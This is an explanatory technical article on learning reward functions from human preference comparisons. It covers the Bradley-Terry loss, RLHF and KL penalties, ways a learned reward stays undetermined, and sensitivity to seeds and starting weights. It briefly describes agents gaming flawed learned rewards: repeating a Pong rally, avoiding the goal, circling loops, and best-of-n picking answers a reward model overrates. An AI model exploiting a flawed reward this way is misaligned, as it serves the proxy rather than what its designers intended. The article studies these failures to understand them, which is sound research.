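# Reward degeneracy and sensitivity to setup in learning rewards from human preferences

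## How is a reward learned from human comparisons?

Machine-learning methods that learn a reward from human preferences infer a goal from people's choices. A person looks at two examples of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learns to give the preferred example in each pair a higher number, and a second program trains to earn high numbers. Researchers usually call this preference-based reinforcement learning when the second program controls a robot or plays a game, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is a language model.

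These methods exist because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward something other than what its designer wanted. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and is not shaped like a human. People find it easier to compare behaviours than to give them absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found, as Christiano and colleagues had, that people struggle to give such scores consistently.

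### The terms, with a robot arm

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In Reacher, a common test task, a simulated robot arm has to bring its fingertip to a red target. Time is divided into short steps. The state is the situation at one step, here the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the target. The agent is the program that controls the arm. An action is what the agent does next, here how hard it drives each motor. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

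A reward is a number assigned to a step. For example, it could be the negative of the distance from fingertip to target, so that the reward is higher when the fingertip is closer. The return is the sum of the rewards over a period of time, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

Normally someone writes the reward by hand. In preference learning, a labeller instead compares two segments, which are short stretches of states and actions played back as video. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. For Reacher, the researchers told labellers that the green dot on the arm should be as close as possible to the red dot, and that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This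 goal differs from "minus the distance", under which the two clips could tie. Labellers could also call a tie. If they said that they could not tell, the researchers left the pair out.

### From choices to numbers

To get from choices to rewards, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring segment A to segment B depends on their returns:

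P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over the steps of A. The second form is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose each clip of the arm has four steps. In clip A, the fingertip moves toward the target and the rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, for a return of −2.0. In clip B, the fingertip barely moves and the rewards are −0.8, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.7, for a return of −3.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 3 would give about 95%, and equal returns would give 50%.

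The reward model starts with arbitrary outputs, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all recorded pairs:

loss = − Σ ( y(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · log P(B preferred to A) )

If the labeller chose A, then y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising answer changes the weights more. The label applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which step earned the preference, so the reward for single steps has to be inferred from many overlapping comparisons.

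The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns. Because the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both returns by 20 and leaves the prediction at 73%. Since the data don't determine the reward's zero point, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training on them. *PrefO2O* (2026), a robot-learning method, still starts from the same kind of segment, formula and loss.

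### The online loop

Christiano and colleagues did not collect all their comparisons first and train afterwards. They ran a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, at first a random one, and the program records its behaviour.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments out of the recordings and shows them to the labeller.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons gathered so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's outputs as the reward, and the agent goes back to acting.

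In their version these processes ran at the same time. To choose which pairs to show people, they trained three reward models separately (an ensemble) and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, to allow for mistakes. Training took about 700 human comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human work.

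The repetition matters because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and a reward model trained only on clumsy early attempts must soon score quite different ones. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

The reward in this loop keeps changing as the agent learns, which destabilizes many learning algorithms. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which cope with a changing reward but need a great deal of experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) reduced the amount needed with *PEBBLE*. Their agent first explores without a task, earning an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied behaviour rather than random twitching. It then learns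 with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses a store of past experience. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every step in the store, so no outdated rewards remain. Like the earlier system, it uses three reward models, and it keeps their outputs between −1 and 1. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks.

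Many later studies build on PEBBLE. *PRIMT* (2025) used it as the base for every method it compared, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) added its technique for handling unreliable labellers to PEBBLE. Much of what researchers know about learned rewards in control tasks is therefore about rewards learned with PEBBLE's particular design, including its bounded outputs.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

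Running a half-trained policy on a physical robot to produce clips can be slow or dangerous. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided this by picking pairs of segments from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and asking for preferences between them. They fitted the reward model to these preferences, used it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and then ran offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recordings alone. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in an open maze. From human comparisons of short snippets, the method produced a policy that circled the maze counter-clockwise, although no recording contained a full circle.

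*PrefMoE* (2026) follows the same order of fitting, relabelling and policy training. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical approach as fitting a reward or preference model and then running offline reinforcement learning. This is convenient, but the labeller never sees what the final policy does, so if the reward is wrong about some behaviour outside the recordings, no later comparison corrects it.

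### Language models

For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the starting state and the model is the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. For a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the loss is −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the whole answer gets a single score, whereas the robot arm got a reward at each step. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the score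 is given at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

Left to chase the score alone, a language model can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and its starting model ρ, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over answers y that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π favours answers that ρ would rarely give. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the modified reward

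R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm is 4.6, and at β = 0.05, a value from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the answer loses 0.23 points. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy varied, and to keep it within the range of text where the reward model's scores still meant something. In their story-continuation tasks it also did part of the job itself, since labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent.

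Another experiment tested whether it helps to keep collecting comparisons during training. The alternative is offline training, which in language-model work often means only that all the compared text comes from the original model, while the policy still generates new text during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing comparisons to the offline one 71% of the time. For the style tasks, continuing to collect comparisons made no real difference.

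RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. Lambert places it after instruction training and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some methods drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences.

A reward model can improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated this procedure's KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even a large search stays fairly close to the starting model. Researchers like best-of-n because it optimizes against the reward model without the quirks of a reinforcement-learning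 run.

### Why programs often stand in for people

In many of these experiments, the questions are answered not by a person but by a synthetic labeller, a program that compares the two returns under a known reward. This is fast and nearly free. More importantly, because the experimenter knows the true reward, they can measure how much of it the trained agent earns, rather than ask people whether they like the result, as one can with human labels.

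Gao and colleagues applied the idea to language. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of the human, and had it label 100,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models. They could then track the gold score as a policy trained against a small model. In their set-up, the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. They warned that this could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

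Christiano and colleagues compared human labellers with synthetic ones, which are programs that stand in for people. On simulated robots, human answers were typically 50 to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. People did better on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot standing upright. These results are reassuring, but the usual synthetic labeller, unlike a person, never makes mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, calls evaluation on such ideal teachers unrealistic and adds simulated ones that make mistakes, skip questions or give more weight to the end of a clip. *SPEAR* (2026) makes the same criticism and instead gets its labels from models that interpret images and text, which make errors of their own.

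Even without labeller errors, there is more than one way to generate the answers. In the example above, Christiano and colleagues' labeller would pick clip A every time. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) instead draws answers at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so A would win about 73 times in 100. Both methods show that A is better, but only the random answers give the reward model evidence about how much better.

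### Two questions about the result

Even if the agent reaches the target by the end of the loop, the reward model may not have captured the task. McKinney and colleagues point out that an agent trained alongside a reward model can behave well even when training a new agent on the finished reward fails to produce the same behaviour.

Another question is whether repeating the experiment would give the same reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they gave different rewards to the outputs of a policy optimised against one of them.

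The two questions can have different answers. A procedure that returned the same constant reward on every run would be repeatable but useless. Two runs could also produce visibly different rewards that both work for training the arm to reach the target.

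## When is a learned reward degenerate, and why do comparisons allow it?

Researchers use the word "degenerate" for several different faults. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the simplest sense, for arbitrary constant rewards, which contain no information. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used it more broadly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from watching someone act well, and by degeneracy they meant that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. That set includes constant rewards, but also rewards that are full of information and wrong. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the term to preferences, meaning that very different reward models can explain the same comparisons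 equally well and lead to very different policies.

A learned reward can also be unbounded, which happens when training can always improve the fit by making the reward values larger. Or it can rank the training clips correctly but give arbitrary values to behaviour that none of them showed.

Fixing one of these faults may not fix another. For example, PEBBLE keeps its reward outputs between −1 and 1, which stops them from growing without limit but does not make the reward unique.

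### What cancels out of a comparison

As in the robot-arm example, adding a constant c to the reward of every step leaves the predicted preference between two equally long clips unchanged. More comparisons of this kind cannot determine c, because they fit every value of c equally well.

In a language model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward r(x, y) has no effect on the comparisons, because the labeller compares two answers to the same prompt and f(x) cancels. A reward model can therefore give 8 to a poor answer to one prompt and 2 to a good answer to another without any penalty in training. The best policy stays the same, since f(x) does not depend on what the policy writes. The added term does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every answer that scores below 3.

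When an agent acts over many steps and can influence how long the episode lasts, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. A four-step route earns −4 and a ten-step route earns −10, so the agent learns to take the shortest route. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the four-step route earns 4, the ten-step route earns 10, and wandering forever earns more than either. The agent then learns to avoid the goal, even though both rewards rank segments of equal length the same way. If all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same.

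Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds where episodes end at a goal. Without a stopgap fix, the standard method performed "catastrophically poorly" with both human and synthetic preferences.

Fixing the average reward at a standard value removes the ambiguity, but only by convention. *Parenting* (2019) describes a reward of +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. If the convention subtracts 0.5 from every step, a shortcut that causes the side effect beats the safe route when it saves more than two steps. If the convention adds 0.5 instead, the agent does better by never finishing. *Parenting* notes that one can tune the average by experiment for each problem, which requires another way to recognise good behaviour.

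Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes because an episode's ending gives away information about the task. In their robot tasks, falling over brought a penalty, which the agent had to learn, instead of ending the episode. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent. Knox and colleagues suggest that the offset problem may partly explain why fixed-length episodes became common practice. If so, good results on the usual benchmarks are weak evidence of performance on tasks that end when the job is done.

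Labels comparing clips of different lengths would also give information about the constant. If A has four steps and B has three, adding c to the reward at every step changes the difference in returns by c. If a clip reaches the goal early, padding it with steps whose reward stays at zero has a similar effect.

### Changes that do no harm

Some changes to a reward look drastic and leave the best behaviour untouched. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a family of them, now called potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the episode, and define

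R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less when it is below 1. Along a run of steps, the Φ terms cancel in pairs, and a segment of n steps with return G gets the new return

G′ = G + γⁿ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

Over a complete episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(first state). The agent cannot change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any other change may lead to worse policies, unless one assumes more about the environment.

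In the grid world, let Φ(s) be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 1. Every step used to earn −1, but now a step toward the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2. The new reward immediately distinguishes good steps from mistakes, yet both rewards have the same optimal policies. Whether comparisons can distinguish the two rewards depends on the clips. When a single step toward the goal is compared with a single step away, the old reward predicts a 50% chance that the step toward the goal is preferred, and the new one predicts 88%. For complete episodes from the same start, the two rewards make identical predictions.

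Shaping also explains why adding the same constant to the reward can be harmless in one task and disastrous in another. In a discounted task that never ends, adding c to every step is the same as shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the task can end, Φ has to be zero in the terminal state, so adding a constant is no longer shaping.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward remains undetermined even with infinite data from a labeller who behaves exactly as the model assumes. They call a reward partially identifiable if the data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. This is a problem only if the candidates differ in a way that matters for the intended use.

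| Comparisons | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry answers about clips of any length, from any state | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Bradley-Terry answers about complete trajectories from a starting state | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards for transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Errorless answers about clips of any length | At least the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zero at zero; transitions that cannot happen |
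| Errorless answers about complete trajectories | At least the scale, the same kind of shaping, and transitions the agent cannot reach |

The first row is consistent with the argument about constants because its comparisons include single steps set against empty clips, and preferring a step to an empty clip shows where zero reward lies. Experiments with clips of one fixed length lack these comparisons, so their data reveal less about the reward than the first row indicates. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on clip length to future work.

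Errorless answers leave more reward functions possible because they show which clip is better but not by how much. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble averages +0.5 if the win is worth 11, which makes it the better choice, but −0.5 if the win is worth 9, which makes it the worse one. An errorless labeller ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels cannot show which action is better.

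A Bradley-Terry labeller would prefer safety to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Enough labels could therefore distinguish the two values, but nobody is likely to collect that many.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the correct order, so the Bradley-Terry model is not necessary. This is right for best-of-n selection, where only the top answer counts. But the correct order is not enough for the gamble, where the agent must weigh the size of a win against the size of a loss. It is also not enough when training includes a KL penalty, because the size of the reward gaps then determines how far the policy moves from its starting model. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the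 penalty's strength β by 10.

Even in the first row, comparisons don't constrain the reward for transitions that cannot happen in the training environment. If a robot moves somewhere with different physics, some of these transitions may become possible, and their reward will be whatever the network happens to output.

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They compare a clip of a car speeding toward a wall it has not yet hit with a clip of a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Adding a constant to the reward can change which decisions are best, so it can also change regret, and they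 prove that unlimited regret-based preferences determine a reward with the right optimal policies. The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens if people judge regret but the program assumes that they add up rewards. The program then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. In the grid world, this is the shaped reward above, 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. This may explain why the standard method often works so well. But if small errors make the learned values around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent may get more reward by circling than by reaching the goal.

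### Is zero reward always a solution?

Verma and Kambhampati go further, writing that in preference learning a reward of zero in every state "will always be a solution", however many comparisons one collects. They credit the point to Ng and Russell.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward counts as a solution if the observed behaviour is optimal under it. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because all behaviour earns the same under it and so the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

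Researchers in that field therefore add a rule for choosing among the solutions. Ng and Russell looked for the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) similarly maximises the gap in expected reward between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies methods that add a bonus for randomness in the policy. With this bonus, each reward has exactly one optimal policy. The optimal policy for zero reward is uniformly random, so zero reward no longer fits an expert who acts with a purpose.

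In preference learning with the Bradley-Terry loss, a zero reward gives both clips in every pair the same return, so each has a predicted probability of ½ of being preferred. The loss on each comparison is then −log ½, or about 0.693. Verma and Kambhampati train with this loss, so a zero reward is a solution only if no other reward has a lower loss.

Suppose four people compare clips A and B, and three prefer A. Write d for the gap R(A) − R(B). The average loss is

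L(d) = −¾ · log σ(d) − ¼ · log σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − ¾. At d = 0 the slope is −¼, so widening the gap lowers the loss. The minimum comes where σ(d) = ¾, which gives d = log 3, or about 1.10, and a loss of 0.562. If a fraction p of labellers prefer A, the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero only when they split evenly.

Zero reward is the best fit for some datasets, such as one in which every comparison splits evenly, or one in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often. It would also satisfy a method that only required R(A) to be at least as large as R(B). But zero is not a solution in general, and the claim that it is one is wrong for the method in question. The weaker claim, that a few comparisons are consistent with many different rewards, is still true, and it is the one that matters for the paper's experiments on starting weights.

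### When one side always wins

Now suppose all four people prefer A. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−d)), which is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

Training does not usually diverge, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 5, the slope is about 1% of its value at zero. The gap keeps growing slowly until training stops. Its final size depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and any penalty on large weights, so it is a poor measure of how much better A is.

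Unanimous labels are common. They occur whenever each pair has only one label, and a synthetic labeller that never errs produces them however many times it labels each pair. Whenever a network can rank every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss. Contradictory labels limit how large the rewards grow, as do pairs that the network cannot tell apart.

Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which makes their predicted probability 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05. A surprising answer then adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, however large the gap d, but the best gap is still infinite if A wins at least 95% of the time. PEBBLE's bounds on the reward keep the gap finite. With four-step clips, the gap is at most 8, and a unanimous preference between clips with no steps in common pushes the rewards toward 1 on every step of A and −1 on every step of B. Methods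 that train a policy directly on preferences put the same pressure on the policy's probabilities.

### What fixes the scale

Comparisons determine the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward if the answers are random in the way the model assumes, the labels are mixed enough that no reward ranks them all correctly, and the level of randomness is fixed in advance. The scale then depends on how consistent the labellers are. If the true reward of option A is 2 higher than that of option B, the model predicts that 88% of labellers will choose A. If only 73% do, the learned gap is 1. This difference in scale doesn't change the best policy unless there is a KL penalty, in which case less consistent labellers produce a policy that stays closer to its starting model.

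Asking people how much better one answer is than another can still leave the scale of the reward undetermined. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on labels with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their method learns cut points on the scale of reward gaps, so that a gap between 1 and 3, for example, might count as "better". They prove that if every training pair falls between the right cut points, multiplying all the rewards and cut points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. For example, a gap of 20 between cut points at 10 and 30 fits better than a gap of 2 between cut points at 1 and 3. The set of solutions is therefore unbounded, and in their experiments the cut points kept growing until they added a penalty on large ones.

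That penalty acts on the cut points, not on the rewards. Under their likelihood loss, the top grade has no upper cut point, so widening the reward gap for a pair with that label can still lower the loss. An older method, which they criticise as arbitrary, does set a finite target gap for every pair. It treats the four strengths of preference as probabilities of, say, 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which correspond to best gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. These probabilities are indeed arbitrary, but they fix the scale of the rewards.

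Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model made 282 ranking errors on a standard test, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and that the average gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Making fewer errors is a clear improvement, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the two models may use different units, and a penalty on the cut points may shrink gaps in both directions.

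Bradley-Terry models have another limitation here. A small gap can mean that two answers are about equally good or that people disagree strongly about them. Gaussian reward models try to separate these cases by giving each answer an average reward r and a spread s. The chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

Φₙ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φₙ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that preferences alone cannot determine r and s. Averages of 2 and 1 with spreads of 1 predict a 76% preference, and so do averages of 20 and 10 with spreads of 10. Adding a constant to both averages changes nothing either.

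They fix this by asking, for single answers, whether the quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. These two labels, called anchors, determine both the average and the spread. Suppose an answer exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%. Its average is then 1, and since 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one spread below its average, its spread must be about 1.

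Preference datasets rarely contain such labels. Fang and colleagues derived them from scores given by other reward models or by language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The outside model's scores therefore determine the learned reward's zero point and unit.

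## How much depends on the random seed and the starting weights?

When many rewards fit the same comparisons, which one a training run returns depends partly on the random seed. The seed sets the reward model's starting weights and the order of its training comparisons. In the online loop, it also affects how the agent explores, and therefore which clips the labeller sees.

### Uneven rewards before the first answer

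An untrained reward model already assigns every state a reward. Verma and Kambhampati mapped these rewards in two gridworlds, of 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells, where an agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. They drew the random starting weights with standard methods (Xavier, Kaiming and orthonormal initialisation). These methods control the spread of the weights, but the resulting rewards were "patchy", with peaks that appeared in arbitrary cells and moved when the seed changed.

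The agent trains on the random starting rewards before the labels can correct them, so it drifts toward whichever cells happen to score well. In many of the first questions, the labeller then has to compare two nearly identical trajectories, which is tiring and reveals little. The agent did much better when the starting rewards happened to rise toward the goal than when they rose in other directions. Some researchers see the random start as useful because it makes the agent explore. Verma and Kambhampati accept that it can produce varied clips, but argue that starting with even rewards works better.

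Their remedy uses data that PEBBLE collects anyway in its initial exploration, which lasted 15 episodes here. Verma and Kambhampati take the states the agent visited and train the reward model once to give all of them the same value ε, by minimising

loss = Σ |R(s) − ε|

over the visited states s. They set ε to 0.4. This value cancels in a comparison between equally long clips, so what matters is that the starting rewards are equal. The step needs no labels, and PEBBLE then runs as before.

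On the 7 × 7 grid, this method earned more of the true reward than Xavier, orthonormal, all-ones and all-zeros starting weights. It also varied less between runs than all of them except all-zeros, which performed poorly. The all-zeros runs probably varied so little because they all failed in the same way. In a standard network with every weight at zero, no hidden unit responds to the input, so training can change only a constant added to the output, and that constant cancels too. On the 15 × 15 grid, the method beat Kaiming initialisation.

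This evidence is thin because the 7 × 7 results average only three runs per method, and the labeller was a program that compared true returns without error. Fifteen episodes can also cover much of a small grid, whereas a robot's early exploration covers very little of its state space, and a network trained to give flat rewards on visited states can give uneven ones elsewhere. The claim of lower variation has the weakest support, because with three runs per method, one standard deviation must be about six times the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The remedy also does not reduce the ambiguity, since just as many reward functions fit the labels as before.

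### When the starting weights choose between opposite rewards

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* offers a better-tested case, with 200 seeds per setting. Its program learns one reward from several labellers, some of whom may answer at random or consistently prefer the worse clip. It also learns a trust value α for each labeller, and it predicts that labeller k prefers clip A to clip B with probability

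σ( αₖ · (R(A) − R(B)) )

A trust value near zero makes the program ignore the labeller's answers, and a negative one makes it reverse them. The predictions depend only on the product of reward and trust, so changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves them the same. Two solutions therefore fit the data equally well, one that rewards the task and another that rewards the opposite and gives the honest labellers negative trust values.

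The scale of the starting rewards largely determines which solution training reaches. The table gives the share of runs that reached the right solution, defined as a learned reward with a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward.

| Labellers | Large random starting rewards | Starting rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
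| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

If the reward starts at zero, the first update counts all labellers equally, so the majority sets the reward's direction. This fails completely when most labellers are adversarial. A large random starting reward already has a direction before anyone has answered. The program then gives more weight to the labellers who happen to agree with that direction, so the direction persists.

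Moderate starting rewards did little harm. When the typical difference in starting return between two clips was at most 0.5, roughly what a default network produces, at least 92% of runs in which reliable labellers outnumbered adversarial ones reached the correct result. When the difference was 1.4, at most 35% of those runs did.

The method sets the last layer to zero and keeps random weights in the earlier layers. The reward therefore starts at exactly zero in every state, visited or not, and the network can still learn. This gives the uniform starting reward that Verma and Kambhampati wanted, without any exploration data.

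Ordinary preference learning from a single labeller is less fragile than this because reversing the reward makes the predictions worse, so training on the labels counteracts a bad start. The 200-seed tests also used a reward function with only 16 weights and a fixed set of comparisons, with no agent involved. The experiments with simulated robots used 10 seeds and compared learning methods, not starting scales.

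### Twenty-five reward models from the same comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the main early study of seeds for language models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five copies differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts, replies from an assistant, and whether summaries of news articles were true to the originals.

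The 25 models performed about equally well on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries and 69.2% for assistant replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

Yet the models often chose different answers. Given the same 16 candidates, two of the largest models with different pretraining seeds picked the same best summary 40% of the time and the same best reply 44% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed 57% of the time on summaries and 55% on replies. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time. The smallest models agreed about as often as the largest, so increasing model size did not reduce the problem. This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data do not fully determine how a model behaves on new inputs. Ordinary held-out accuracy does not reveal it.

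Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the two best answers may be almost equally good, so the scores are more informative. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the pick was 2.2 points above its average for a single summary. The gain was about 2.0 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and about 1.7 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. So roughly a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the pretraining seed changed. This happens because picking the best of many answers favours those that the model overrates, and other models don't overrate all of the same ones. The true loss may be larger, because this comparison can't detect errors that all the models share.

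During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

### What ensembles gained

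If different models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models that differed in either their fine-tuning seed or their pretraining seed. They combined the scores in four ways, using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it.

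Most of these need the scores to share a zero point, and comparisons leave each model free to add its own constant for each prompt. Suppose one model gives answers A and B the scores 8 and 6, and another gives them −1 and 1. The minimum always comes from the second model, so B wins only because the first model's constant is high. The mean avoids this problem, since the constants raise both answers equally. To make the other rules meaningful, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss,

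η · ( r(x, c) + r(x, d) )²

where c is the chosen answer, d is the rejected one, and η is 0.01. Scores of 8 and 6 cost 1.96, while 1 and −1 have the same gap and cost nothing. Training therefore centres each pair on zero. The penalty doesn't stop the gap from growing, and it centres a pair of excellent answers at the same point as a pair of terrible ones.

The next table shows how often the answer picked by the largest reward models beat an answer from the starting policy. A still larger T5 reward model judged the answers, and the ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

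| Task | Single model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

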